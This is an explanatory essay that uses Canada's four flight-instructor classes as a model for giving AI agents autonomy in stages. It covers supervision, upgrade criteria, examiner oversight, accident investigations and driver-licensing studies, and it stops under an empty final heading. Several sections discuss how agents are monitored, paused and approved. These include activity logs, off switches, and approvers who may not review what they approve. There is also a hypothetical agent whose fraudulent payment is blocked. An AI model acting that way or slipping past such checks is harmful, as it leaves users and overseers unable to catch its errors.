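# Canada's flight instructor classes as a model for giving AI agents autonomy in stages

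## The four instructor classes and the question for AI agents

In Canada, a pilot who has just qualified to teach flying holds a Class 4 flight instructor rating, the lowest of four. The new instructor may fly with students, teach them the exercises and judge when they are ready to fly alone. But before a student's first solo flight, a senior instructor must check the student's progress and countersign the training record. Class 4 instructors work under this supervision until their record is good enough for them to reach Class 3. Class 2 and Class 1 instructors also have authority over other instructors.

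Companies and regulators face a similar decision about when to give AI agents more autonomy, and on what evidence. AI agents are software systems that use AI models to carry out tasks. They can stop for a person's approval at every step or work for hours unsupervised. Canada's instructor classes answer the same question in detail for human beginners. Whether they are a good model for agents depends on what makes them reasonable for instructors and whether those conditions also hold for agents.

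### What each class may do

The privileges of the four classes come from the Government of Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations*. For aeroplanes they are as follows.

| Class | What the instructor may do | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Teach students for a recreational permit, a pilot licence, a night rating or a rating to fly above cloud; authorize solo flights; recommend students for flight tests and for those two ratings | Works under a supervising instructor, within a certified flight training unit (a flight school) |
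| 3 | Everything a Class 4 may do; act as chief instructor of a unit that has no other instructor | No supervising instructor |
| 2 | Everything a Class 3 may do; supervise Class 4 instructors; act as chief instructor of any unit | No supervising instructor |
| 1 | Everything a Class 2 may do; train people for the instructor rating itself | No supervising instructor |

Under Transport Canada's *Personnel Licensing and Training Standards Respecting Flight Crew Permits, Licences and Ratings*, the supervising instructor, who holds a Class 1 or 2 rating, approves the Class 4 instructor's training programme for each student. The supervisor also decides how often to check each student's progress and carries out the checks, at least once before the first solo and once before the flight test, the practical examination in the air for a permit or licence. The supervisor countersigns the student's record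 for every first solo and every flight test recommendation, and certifies the form on which the Class 4 instructor logs students' results. These duties don't require the supervisor to be in the aeroplane during ordinary lessons. A Class 4 instructor spends most working hours alone with a student, and supervision is concentrated at a few points where a wrong judgement could have serious consequences.

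As the first two rows of the table show, Class 3 adds almost nothing to what the instructor may teach. The one new privilege is serving as chief instructor at a school with no other instructors. Helicopter instructors don't gain even that, so their Class 3 privileges are exactly those of Class 4. The difference is that a Class 3 instructor no longer works under a supervising instructor. Transport Canada normally requires no flight test of the instructor for this upgrade, because it depends largely on how the instructor's students did in their own flight tests.

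The upper steps change what an instructor may do, whereas the lower ones change how closely the instructor is supervised. A new Class 2 instructor, who was already teaching unsupervised, gains authority over beginner instructors. A Class 1 instructor can also train new instructors.

The Government of Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2025) allow a Class 4 instructor to teach in ultra-light aeroplanes without the supervision that applies to other lessons. Whether the instructor needs a countersignature for a student's first solo can therefore depend on the aircraft.

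### Agents, autonomy and scope

The word "agent" has no settled meaning in AI. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement to the 1970s and finds that leading companies still disagree. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own processes and tool use. A loose definition is enough here: an AI agent is a software system, built on one or more AI models, that takes actions such as sending messages, changing files or making payments to reach a goal.

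People often use the word "autonomy" for two things at once. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish this from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends on the agent's tools. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody checking its sums has high autonomy and little agency. An agent with a browser, a code editor and access to files has high agency but little autonomy if it pauses for feedback before each move.

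"Scope" here means the part of agency that a developer or customer can set directly, which is the tasks, tools and permissions an agent has. Moving from Class 4 to Class 3 raises an instructor's autonomy but barely changes scope, while moving up to Class 2 and then Class 1 widens scope.

Some proposals for governing agents make the same distinction. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists the scope of an agent's actions, whether they can be reversed, and the agent's level of autonomy as separate sources of risk. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a technical framework from November 2026, goes further and defines autonomy independently of permission. On its scale, an agent at level A2 may take a consequential action only after a person approves it, while an agent at A3 may take such actions alone within set bounds. The step from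 A2 to A3 resembles the move from Class 4 to Class 3, though a Class 4 instructor needs approval for far fewer decisions. At A4 the agent may also delegate some of its authority to other agents, so the scale, like the top of the Canadian system, treats power over others as a further level of trust.

A company that is pleased with how an agent issues refunds can stop reviewing them, or it can keep reviewing them and let the agent handle invoices too. A good record on refunds is direct evidence for the first decision but only indirect evidence for the second. Canada's first instructor upgrade relies on direct evidence, because the instructor's record comes from the same kind of teaching that will no longer be supervised.

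### Five levels of autonomy

Scales of automation are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea vehicles remotely, and describes the levels for self-driving cars as its best-known descendant. For agents, the paper adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who name each level after the role left to the user. Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and keep the agent's model, tools and environment the same at every level.

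| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the research request | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarizes reports while the user plans and leads the work | Starts or approves every action |
| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then shares the tasks with the user, who might keep the data analysis | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
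| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which literature to explore further | Can give feedback, ask for changes or pause the agent, but may be unable to take over |
| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a decision such as confirming the report's format | Approves or rejects, and can set in advance which actions need approval |
| L5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report with its own data analysis | Can read the activity log and use an emergency off switch |

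The agent is the same in every row of the table, which supports Feng and colleagues' main claim that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can give a very capable agent a low level of autonomy, or give a limited agent a high level if the task is simple and well bounded. This matters for the comparison with flight instructors because if autonomy simply grew with capability, there would be nothing to decide at each stage of licensing.

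A Class 4 instructor would sit around L4 on this scale, since the instructor works alone and needs a signature for a few consequential decisions, though the supervisor's review of each training programme is closer to L3. The scale also fits only roughly because its five levels depend on how involved the user is, and the user is whoever asked for the work, which may be another AI agent. At a flight school the nearest thing to a user is the student, who is poorly placed to judge the teaching. The supervising instructor is a third party with more expertise than either the student or the Class 4 instructor. An agent whose user approves each payment may therefore have less real supervision than a Class 4 instructor, if the user cannot tell a good payment from a bad one. A Class 3 instructor is not at L5, because students can still ask questions and object, and most schools have a chief instructor.

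Agents on the market already cover all five levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the levels to 30 widely used products as they stood at the end of 2025, using public documents and developers' comments without independent testing. Chat assistants mostly worked at L1 to L3, and browser agents at L4 to L5. Business platforms worked at L1 or L2 while a customer was setting up an agent, but once switched on, the agent often ran at L3 to L5, triggered by an event such as an incoming email. A single product could also work at several levels, so a user of ChatGPT Agent might not expect a particular request to lead to real actions on the web.

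The index contains little evidence that these products earned their levels the way an instructor earns Class 3. For 25 of the 30, the developer had disclosed no internal safety results, so an outsider could seldom see what evidence supported the level. The developers may still have run trial periods privately.

### The analogy as an argument

The case for giving agents a ladder like Canada's can be set out in steps. Canada ends the supervision of a Class 4 instructor on the strength of a good record under supervision. That is a reasonable policy for instructors if the following hold:

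1. **Prediction.** A record of past work predicts future conduct, including conduct after the supervision has ended.
2. **Identity.** The one who gets the upgrade is the same one whose work the supervisor observed.
3. **Detection.** Supervisors notice failures when they happen.
4. **Bounded harm.** Mistakes made during the trial do limited damage.
5. **Reversibility.** If the upgrade turns out to be a mistake, someone can take the autonomy back.

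If the same five things are true of an AI agent, then a good record under supervision is a reason to supervise it less. If detection or identity fails, the record is meaningless, however long it is. Bounded harm and reversibility affect how much damage would result if a company were wrong to reduce supervision. The smaller that damage, the shorter the record the company can reasonably act on, though even a long record may not be enough if the damage would be great.

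A record earned under supervision may not predict how well an instructor or agent will do alone. A supervising instructor checks a Class 4 instructor's student and approves the recommendation before the flight test, so students who are not ready may never take it. A run of passes is therefore evidence about the instructor and the supervisor together, and the upgrade removes the supervisor. Similarly, suppose an agent that needs approval for risky actions proposes ten payments, and a person blocks the one that would have gone to a fraudster. If the company counts only completed payments, the agent's record is nine out of nine. To learn how the agent would do alone, the company has to count the blocked payment too.

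It is clear who holds a flight instructor rating because the rating goes on an individual's pilot licence. Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Canadian Aviation Regulations (Personnel Licensing and Training)* (2025) made that link explicit by rewording the references to people who hold one. People change too, but mostly slowly. A deployed agent is an exact combination of model version, instructions, tools and memory, and its operator can change any of these quickly. Staufer and colleagues found that 9 of their 30 products explicitly let the customer choose among models from different companies, so a product can keep its name while the model underneath it changes. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would therefore lapse when an agent's technical specifications or surroundings change.

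The Canadian supervisor detects problems by examining the students directly, and so does not have to rely on the instructor's account of them. Someone overseeing an agent often has less information. Ten of the 30 products in the index gave users a detailed trace of the agent's actions. Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user hit a limit. Even a detailed trace does not help much if nobody reads it, and Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep human approvers from approving actions without reviewing them.

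A beginner's mistake in an aeroplane can kill people, but the number is limited because one instructor teaches in one aeroplane at a time. A company can run a thousand copies of an AI agent at once, all with the same flaw, so the limit has to come from the agent's scope and from a preference for actions that someone can undo. Staufer and colleagues describe one case where scope limits harm fairly well. HubSpot's Breeze agents work mainly on a customer's internal databases and tools, which limits their effect on the outside world.

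Canadian law makes an instructor's autonomy reversible. Ratings expire, and too many failed flight tests among an instructor's students can lead to official follow-up. Reversing an AI agent's autonomy requires, at minimum, a way to stop the agent. Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four others had no documented way to do so, although they act on their own, and some business platforms could only stop every agent at once. Stopping an agent is also a cruder remedy than putting it back under supervision. Follow-up in Canada can include observing the instructor's lessons, which is possible only because flight schools still have people who know how to do the work.

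## What a Canadian instructor must show to move up

Suppose a pilot named Denise passes the flight test for a Class 4 aeroplane instructor rating in January 2026. Her progress from then on is governed by Transport Canada's licensing standard, in the version in force since 17 December 2025. That version kept the four instructor classes, and all four were still in the Government of Canada's regulations in June 2026.

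Before Denise meets a student, she must hold a commercial pilot licence, complete at least 25 hours of ground school on how to teach and 30 hours of flight instruction in presenting the lessons, and score at least 70% on a written examination. A Class 1 instructor must also certify in a letter that she is competent to take the flight test. By the time the supervised period begins, she has shown that she can teach, so its purpose is to show how her teaching works on real beginners, which an examiner can't see in a single session.

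### The first students

Denise's first student, Luc, wants a private pilot licence. Her supervising instructor compares her training programme for him with the official training manual and instructor guide. The supervisor later makes the two required checks, one before Luc's first solo and one before his flight test.

A misjudgement by Denise would be hardest to correct at Luc's first solo and his flight test. On the solo, nobody sits beside him to take the controls. If he passes the test, he gets a licence and no longer needs an instructor. During an ordinary lesson, Denise can correct most of what goes wrong, including much of what her own poor explanations cause, so a second opinion is less useful.

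Transport Canada's *Standard 428*, which governs how flight tests run, also requires that the examiner receive a letter from an instructor, no more than 30 days old. The letter certifies that Luc has been through a trial evaluation and is competent enough to take the test. According to Transport Canada's *Pilot Examiner Manual* (2019), a Class 4 instructor's supervisor must countersign the letter and may also give the trial evaluation.

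### Leaving supervision: Class 3

To reach Class 3 under Transport Canada's standard, Denise needs:

- at least 100 hours of dual instruction, in which she and a student fly together, towards a pilot licence;
- at least three students whom she authorized to make their first solo flight;
- at least three students whom she recommended for a flight test and who passed it without a partial re-test;
- for each of these students, at least half of the last ten hours of dual instruction.

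Nothing in the wording stops the same three students from filling both lists, so she could qualify with three students in all.

The rule about the last ten hours determines which instructor gets credit for a student. Students often fly with several instructors, and without the rule Denise could sign the recommendation for a student whom a colleague had trained. The requirement is modest, since a student needs at least 35 hours of flying before the private licence test and Denise could have taught as few as five of them. The instructor who gets the credit therefore did much of the final preparation, but may not have taught the student the most. The same problem arises for an AI agent whenever a person or another agent contributes to the work. A company that wants to credit an agent with a finished report has to know how much of it a colleague rewrote.

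A partial re-test lets a student who failed part of the flight test repeat only that part, after more training and within 30 days. That student can still get a licence but doesn't count towards Denise's three. Oddly, the standard, read literally, does count a student who failed badly enough to need the whole test again and then passed it, because that student didn't take a partial re-test.

The standard is less clear about what happens if one of Denise's students fails. It requires "no fewer than 3" recommended students, "all of whom" passed. Suppose she recommends four students and the third fails. A strict reader could take "all" to cover everyone she has ever recommended. Transport Canada can hardly intend that, because one failure would then keep her in Class 4 for good, no matter how many later students passed.

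Transport Canada's *Instructor's Training Record While Under Direct Supervision* (2004) supports the lenient reading. The form, which the department's Quebec region issued for this upgrade, has three numbered rows for first solos, three for flight tests and none for failures. Denise would list the three students who passed and leave out the one who didn't. The form is regional and more than twenty years old, and neither it nor the current standard has an explicit rule about failures, so the lenient reading is likely but not certain.

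Officials can also check the claims on the form. The supervising instructor signs beside each student's name, certifies the 100 hours and recommends Denise for the rating. She encloses copies of the training records for the last ten dual hours before each solo and each test, so an official can see who taught those hours.

Even if failures don't affect the count of passes, they still go on Denise's flight test record, the official file of how her recommended students did. Too many failures can block the upgrade, but while she has recommended fewer than ten students, official follow-up is required only after more than three. In that case she could move up with three passes and three failures, and three passes are a very small sample anyway.

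### Why Class 3 normally needs no flight test

There is a flight test for Class 3, but Transport Canada's *Standard 428* gives it word for word the same performance criteria for aeroplanes as the Class 4 test. If Denise took it in November 2026, she would be repeating what she did in January. A second pass would mostly confirm the first and add less new evidence than her students' results.

Two groups of instructors do have to take the Class 3 flight test. The first is instructors who apply for Class 3 just as their Class 4 rating expires. The second is instructors from the Canadian Forces, and from countries that have agreed with Canada to exempt each other's instructors, who may skip Class 4. Transport Canada credits this second group with the 100 hours and does not require three solos and three passes under a Canadian supervisor. They must take a course with a Class 1 instructor, get that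 instructor's recommendation, and pass a written examination and the flight test.

Here the test makes up for the fact that no Canadian supervisor observed the instructor's earlier work. A company could similarly give some weight to an AI agent's good record with another customer, but add its own test because it had not observed that work.

### The examiners behind the record

Whether Denise can work unsupervised depends on her students' flight tests. Pilot examiners conduct most of these tests, and government inspectors do the rest. Examiners are experienced pilots from the industry whom the Minister of Transport has authorized. According to Transport Canada's manual, they conduct more than 9,000 flight tests a year.

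The examiner judges what the student can do in the air. For a private licence, the student must recover from a stall and a spiral dive, fly by instruments, navigate, and show how to land after an engine failure. *Standard 428* sets tolerances for these exercises, such as staying within 100 feet of the correct altitude in normal flight. The examiner takes part in the flying only when an exercise or safety requires it. The result doesn't depend on whether the student likes Denise or thinks her lessons are excellent.

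Transport Canada uses the result of a single flight test to judge whether the student meets the standard, whether the recommending instructor is competent, whether the examiner is applying the standard properly and whether the flight school is doing its job. Denise can't keep a bad result out of the file, because the examiner must send in the report within five working days whether the student passed or failed.

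Canada once came close to letting instructors judge their own students, which would be cheaper. All Class 1 and Class 2 instructors could test private pilots until 1969, when the authorities took that power away because of growing concern about private pilots' accident rate. Today an examiner who has taught a student may normally conduct the test only if another instructor gave more than half of the ground and flight training, including the last ten hours in the air, and recommended the student.

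Industry examiners have interests of their own all the same. The manual describes "generosity errors", the habit of marking everyone near the top of the scale, and suggests that an examiner may do this in order to be the one whom candidates prefer. Transport Canada guards against it in several ways:

- During an examiner's training, an inspector may play the candidate and make deliberate mistakes, from minor to critical, to see how the trainee marks them.
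- An inspector monitors each examiner in the first year and normally every two years after that.
- Headquarters compares each examiner's results with the national pattern and shares the data with its regional offices every month. A pass rate consistently well above or below the average can lead to extra monitoring.

These precautions matter for Denise's upgrade because a record of outcomes is only as reliable as the person judging them, and a lenient examiner would make her look like a better teacher than she is.

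### Classes 2 and 1

The upper classes require more experience, a written examination and a flight test of the instructor. The table gives Transport Canada's requirements for aeroplanes.

| | Class 4 to 3 | Class 3 to 2 | Class 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching experience | 100 hours of dual instruction | 500 hours, including 400 of dual instruction | 750 hours, including 600 of dual instruction |
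| Students | Three first solos and three flight test passes | Ten flight test recommendations, at most three of them for the recreational permit | Ten flight test recommendations, at most three of them for the recreational permit |
| Written examination | None | 70% | 80% |
| Flight test of the instructor | Normally none | Yes | Yes |

For Class 3, Denise needs students who passed the flight test. For Classes 2 and 1, she needs students she recommended for the test, whether or not they passed, provided it wasn't a partial re-test. The standard doesn't require ten new students for Class 1, so the ten who counted for Class 2 seem to count again. The number of recommendations shows that she has experience bringing students to the test. Evidence of quality has to come from the flight test record, which can block the upgrade, and from her own examination and flight test.

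A test makes more sense at these steps than at the first one, because the work changes. Denise has never supervised or trained other instructors, so her record with student pilots is only indirect evidence of how well she would do it.

The flight test is a mock lesson that normally takes no more than four hours. The candidate sits where an instructor normally sits. She plans the lesson, teaches the preparatory material on the ground, gives a briefing, flies and teaches in the air, and holds a debriefing. The examiner marks her flying, her teaching and her analysis of a student's performance.

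*Standard 428* uses the same headings for every class and raises the level:

- **Classes 4 and 3.** The candidate may make frequent minor errors in teaching technique, and even some major ones, if a student would still reach an acceptable understanding.
- **Class 2.** The candidate may make very few minor errors, and must know the training and testing standards well enough to supervise a staff of instructors.
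- **Class 1.** The candidate's teaching must be good enough to serve as an example to a student instructor. The candidate must also have the knowledge and skill to train new instructors.

Transport Canada has examiners assign a class to each item of a candidate's performance. The lowest class assigned determines what class the candidate gets, or whether the candidate fails, so excellent flying cannot make up for a poor debriefing.

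The Government of Canada's regulations list the grounds for failing the flight test. Several concern safety in the air, such as not looking out for other aircraft before a manoeuvre or needing the examiner to step in to keep the flight safe. A candidate also fails for using an ineffective teaching technique, or for teaching something that, in the examiner's judgement, would leave a student with a misunderstanding that could lead to a dangerous situation.

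To make that judgement, the examiner has to estimate what a student would have learned from the lesson, whereas the flight test record shows what Denise's actual students could do. But the mock lesson lets the examiner see how Denise teaches and notice a dangerous explanation before any student acts on it.

Transport Canada restricts who can conduct these tests. An examiner for aeroplane instructor ratings must hold a Class 1 rating and have at least 2,000 hours of instructing. The examiner must also have recommended at least ten candidates for the instructor rating, and at least eight of the last ten must have passed on their first attempt. A government inspector conducts the test for an upgrade to Class 1 unless a pilot examiner has specific authority to do so. An inspector also conducts a candidate's first instructor test if the Class 1 instructor who gave more than half of the ground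 or flight training is an examiner for that rating.

Denise risks little by trying for a higher class if she keeps the attempt separate from renewing her current rating. If she fails a test taken only for an upgrade, she keeps her present class until it expires, whereas the Minister must suspend her rating if she fails a renewal test. The examiner has to establish beforehand which kind of test she wants. A Class 2 instructor who failed their most recent instructor flight test must first pass a test to restore the Class 2 rating before moving up to Class 1.

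### When too many students fail

Suppose that in mid-2027 Denise, now in Class 3, has recommended 15 students, and four of the last ten have failed. Transport Canada's limit is three failures among the last ten candidates for pilot permits and licences, so her record requires follow-up. A separate count with the same limit applies to instructors who recommend candidates for the instructor rating.

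Transport Canada acts on the four failures only when it can attribute them to the instructor's performance. The standard has no method for deciding this, but the flight test record helps because it contains a mark for each exercise as well as the overall result. If all four students failed the forced landing, Denise's teaching of that exercise is an obvious possible cause. If they failed four unrelated exercises after long gaps between lessons, through no fault of hers, there is much less reason to attribute the failures to her.

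This requirement protects instructors who take on difficult students. If every failure automatically counted against Denise, she would have a reason to turn away slow learners or hold students back long after they were ready. But someone has to investigate the failures, and a weak instructor may avoid responsibility by blaming the students. A company that counts an AI agent's failures faces the same choice, since bad instructions or a broken tool will cause some of them.

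If Denise caused the failures, the Minister must make sure someone carries out a plan to address them. At a school with an approved operations manual, the chief flight instructor may draw up the plan. It must include observing Denise's lessons on the ground or in the air, consulting the chief instructor and giving Denise remedial instruction. She cannot move up to Class 2 during the follow-up.

Transport Canada then looks at her next five students' tests. If more than two of the five students fail, it may require her to take an instructor flight test. This limit is looser than the one that started the process, because it allows two failures in five, the same rate as four in ten.

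The follow-up rules contain no step that puts Denise back under a supervising instructor. Someone watches some of her lessons, but she keeps her Class 3 privileges in the meantime. The flight test is also poorly suited to returning her to Class 4. A renewal test can leave an instructor with a lower class, but the criteria for Classes 3 and 4 are identical, so an examiner can't use them to tell the two apart. At this level, the examiner can only use the test to find an instructor unfit to hold the rating.

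### Expiry and renewal

Instructors also have to keep showing that they deserve their class. A first rating lasts about one year in Class 4, two in Class 3, three in Class 2 and four in Class 1, counted from the instructor's most recent flight test. Denise took her test in January 2026, so her Class 4 rating runs until 1 February 2027. She reaches Class 3 in November 2026 without a new test, so the two years still count from January 2026, and her new rating runs until 1 February 2028, only one year later than the old one.

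Two of the three ways an instructor can renew a valid rating are to take a flight test and to rely on her record. Her record qualifies if, in the previous 24 months, she has taught for at least 300 hours and at least 80% of the candidates she recommended passed at the first attempt. The pass rate must be based on at least five flight tests, so an instructor with exactly five can have one failure.

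Renewal by record is stricter than the follow-up rule. An instructor whose last ten students included three failures avoids follow-up, but a 70% pass rate is too low to renew on. Transport Canada asks that instructor for other evidence to renew, without treating them as a problem.

The third way to renew is a refresher course, which provides little evidence of how well an instructor teaches. Aviation Solutions' *Congratulations FIRC Class #91* (2026) describes a two-day course of lectures, group activities, break-out sessions and time with industry experts. Such a course may well improve teaching, but an instructor can renew this way without meeting a minimum student pass rate or having an examiner watch a lesson.

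Transport Canada limits how long an instructor can go without a flight test. After two renewals in a row without one, the next renewal must be by flight test. Ratings last longer in the higher classes, so if each renewal runs for the full term, a Class 4 instructor can go about three years between flight tests and a Class 1 instructor about twelve. The record of students' flight test results continues throughout, so bad results among a Class 1 instructor's students can still lead to follow-up. However, an instructor who recommends very few students for flight tests adds almost nothing to that record.

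Once a rating has lapsed, a good record is no longer enough to renew it. Within the first 12 months, the instructor needs a flight test. Between 12 and 24 months, the instructor also needs a recommendation from a Class 1 instructor, and after 24 months must pass the written examination again as well. Instructors who meet these requirements get their old class back, so a Class 3 instructor can return to unsupervised work without another period under a supervising instructor, even after several years away from teaching.

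## Whether staged supervision makes human beginners safer

Nobody seems to have evaluated Canada's instructor classes. No published study appears to compare accident rates in supervised and unsupervised teaching, or to relate an instructor's class to students' pass rates. Transport Canada could do part of this work with records it already keeps, by checking whether an instructor's students did worse in their flight tests after the instructor left supervision. For now, the direct evidence consists mostly of investigations into single accidents.

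### Training accidents in Canada

In August 2023, a Class 4 instructor in Alberta and a student with about 11 hours of flying died after practising spins. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air Transportation Safety Investigation Report A23W0096* (2025), the aircraft lost 1,575 feet in the first spin, climbed only part of the way back, and entered a second spin 2,531 feet above the ground. Official guidance is to finish recovering at least 2,000 feet above the ground, which left about 530 feet for the second spin, about a third of what the first had taken. Instructors at the school usually started spins about 4,000 feet above the ground, but the school's manuals didn't require it.

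The instructor had taught for 363 hours, more than three times the minimum for Class 3. The investigators couldn't determine why the spin recovery failed, and their analysis doesn't cover how the instructor was supervised. A supervisor must check a student's progress before the first solo, but this student hadn't yet qualified for the permit needed to fly alone. If the instructor had a habit of starting spins too low, closer supervision might have caught it, but there is no evidence either way.

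In a similar but older case, a Class 4 instructor with about 400 hours of teaching died with a student in Ontario in April 1999, after a spiral continued too close to the ground. The investigators again found no reason for it, and the Board's *Aviation Investigation Report A99O0079* doesn't mention supervision.

Senior instructors have fatal accidents too. The Board's *Aviation Investigation Report A10O0240* concerns a night flight near Toronto in 2010 that killed an instructor and two students. The instructor had held a Class 1 rating for one month and had taught for about 900 hours, but had only 3.1 hours at night in that type of aircraft. In 2018 a student died flying a helicopter alone on a trip that a Class 2 instructor had approved. That instructor had risen from Class 4 over nine years and had taught for more than 3,000 hours. But he had fewer than the ten hours on that type of helicopter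 required to teach in it when he began training the student three months before the accident, according to the Board's *Air Transportation Safety Investigation Report A18Q0186* (2020). By the time of the accident, he had more than 100.

In both cases, a high class was little evidence of the instructor's experience with particular aircraft or conditions. The same is true of mountain flying, for which Canada has no training requirement. In April 2025, an instructor and student died in a mountain valley in British Columbia on a flight that was supposed to be instrument practice. The instructor had about 1,600 flying hours but, as far as investigators could find, had never practised turning back in a real mountain valley.

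These accidents can't show which class is safest. If Class 4 instructors had half the accidents, whether that was alarming or reassuring would depend on whether they did a tenth of the teaching or most of it. Lightstone (2024), in *Flight training shifts in Canada*, gives a total of 2,603 instructors, some of them inactive, but calculating each class's accident rate would require the hours taught in each class. It would also require the class of every instructor who had an accident, which the Transportation Safety Board of Canada doesn't always publish. Its *Air Transportation Safety Investigation Report A25P0041* (2026), on the mountain accident, gives the instructor's licence and flying hours but not the class.

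### When a second instructor approves

Some investigations show how a senior instructor's approval can fail. In August 2023, a student in Quebec City crashed on his first solo and was seriously injured. According to the Board's *Air Transportation Safety Investigation Report A23Q0088*, a more experienced "check instructor" had flown with the student six days earlier and found problems with his approaches and airspeed control. After three more flights to correct them, the student's own instructor thought he was ready, and the check instructor approved the solo, apparently without flying with him again. The school has since required a repeat evaluation in such cases.

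The check instructor had direct evidence that the student wasn't ready, but only a colleague's word that he had improved. The report doesn't give either instructor's class, so this may not have been a case of a Class 4 instructor under supervision, but the same weakness could arise under that supervision too.

An approval can also fail because the person requesting it and the person granting it rely on the same incomplete information. In September 2019, two recently licensed pilots planned to fly from Mirabel to Sherbrooke at night, each alone in an aircraft. An instructor reviewed the weather with them and consulted the chief instructor before authorizing the flights. The airport forecasts looked acceptable, but an area forecast predicted cloud at 3,000 feet, below the planned altitude of 3,500 feet. The Board's *Air Transportation Safety Investigation Report A19Q0153* (2021) does not establish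 whether anyone had looked at that forecast. One pilot lost control in cloud and died. The other also lost control but recovered and flew back.

The Board's *Aviation Investigation Report A94A0242* describes an accident that happened soon after an instructor left supervision by moving from Class 4 to Class 3 in September 1994. One of his students flew a first solo and, after a two-hour break, a second. The instructor had always flown with students before their second solo, but skipped the check this time because the student was above average and conditions hadn't changed. The student, who had misunderstood the standard approach, landed short of the runway and hit a frozen snowbank. He escaped before fire destroyed the aircraft.

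The upgrade may not be to blame for this mistake. Today's rules require a supervisor's countersignature only for the first solo, so a Class 4 instructor could make the same mistake without anyone else's approval. The case is better evidence that a good impression of a student can lead an instructor to drop a useful check, which is also a risk for anyone overseeing an AI agent that has been doing well.

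### The supply of supervisors

Supervision also depends on having enough experienced instructors. The Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities' *Evidence* (2019) contains testimony from two people who ran flight schools. Marc Vanderaegen, from British Columbia, said that many graduates were going straight to airlines instead of teaching first. Fewer instructors were therefore rising to the classes that can supervise beginners or train new instructors. Caroline Farly, from Quebec, said that most working Class 1 instructors were over 50, and that a pilot could now reach Class 1 after only one or two seasons.

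Neither witness offered a survey, both had trouble finding staff, and Vanderaegen was asking for public funding. They also testified before the pandemic, which changed airline hiring. But if they were right, a school could satisfy every rule with a supervisor who had little more experience than the person being supervised. The system of instructor classes can't correct for this, because its supervisors come from within it.

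### New instructors in other countries

The United States has no general supervised stage for new instructors. A newly qualified instructor can authorize a student's first solo without a countersignature, although some schools add their own checks. Federal rules do restrict who can teach other instructors, normally requiring two years as an instructor and 200 hours of teaching.

The European Union is stricter than Canada at the start. A new instructor works under supervision and can't authorize a student's first solo flight or first solo cross-country flight. The restriction ends after 100 hours of instruction and 25 supervised student solo flights. The United Kingdom inherited these rules when it left the Union. The rules require the same number of teaching hours as Canada's, but they count solo flights instead of flight test passes, so lifting the restriction doesn't depend on an independent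 examiner's assessment of the students. In Australia, instructors in the lowest of three grades, Grade 3, work under a more senior instructor.

A difference in accident rates between the United States, which has no supervised stage, and Canada or Europe would be hard to attribute to supervision. The countries also differ in weather, terrain, aircraft, how they estimate training hours, and who becomes an instructor. American airlines generally can't hire pilots with fewer than 1,500 hours, so many new pilots teach to build up their hours, whereas Vanderaegen described Canadian graduates who could skip teaching. A more convincing study would follow one country before and after it changed its supervision rules and compare it with similar countries that kept theirs.

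### Learner drivers

Studies of that kind exist for driving, and they show why a fall in accidents can be hard to explain. A supervised stage can reduce **exposure** by keeping beginners out of dangerous situations. It can produce **learning**, so that they make fewer mistakes later. It can also work by **screening**, if the weakest beginners never reach the next stage.

Screening can improve a group's results even if nobody in it improves. Suppose that 80 of 100 beginners each make two serious mistakes in every 100 tasks and the other 20 each make ten. The average is 3.6. If the weaker 20 drop out, it falls to two.

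Most people who enter graduated driver licensing eventually get a full licence, so it works mainly by limiting beginners' exposure to risk and helping them learn, rather than by screening out unsafe drivers. In a typical programme, beginners first drive with an experienced adult beside them. They may then drive unsupervised, but not late at night or with several teenage passengers. These restrictions end after some months without serious trouble.

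Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) reviewed 34 studies of 21 graduated licensing programmes in *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*. Crashes fell in every place studied. Among 16-year-olds, the median fall in the first year was 15.5% for all crashes and 21% for crashes with injuries, each based on five studies. None of the studies were randomized trials, and most compared crash rates before and after a new law, so other changes at the time could have contributed. The rates were also per head of population, so a law that only delayed driving would lower them even if each new driver were as dangerous as before.

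That would still save lives unless the danger returned later. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) looked for this in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, using American data from 1986 to 2007. In states with the strongest programmes, the fatal crash rate was 26% lower among 16-year-old drivers than in states without the main restrictions, but 12% higher among 18-year-olds. The rate for ages 16 to 19 combined did not clearly differ.

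The rise has at least two possible explanations. Some teenagers may have waited until 18, when many states no longer applied the restrictions, and so missed the supervised stage. Others may have gone through it with too little practice at the driving it restricted, such as night driving. Either way, the good results at 16 overstated how much safer these drivers would be once the restrictions ended.

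The best evidence of learning comes from Sweden, which lowered the age for supervised practice from 17½ to 16 in 1993 but kept the licensing age at 18, giving learners up to two years to practise. *Sixteen years age limit for learner drivers in Sweden* (Gregersen et al., 2000) found that those who started early had nearly 120 hours of practice on average, well over twice as much as learners had before. After they got their licences, their accident risk was about 40% lower. But families chose whether to start early, and those who did differed from the rest in other ways, which probably explains part of the gap.

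These studies make it plausible that a supervised stage helps flight instructors, though for different reasons. Canada's lowest class does little to reduce exposure except at the first solo and the flight test, because Class 4 instructors already teach almost everything, including spins. The class system relies more on learning and screening, and no one has measured how much of either takes place.

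### Trainee doctors

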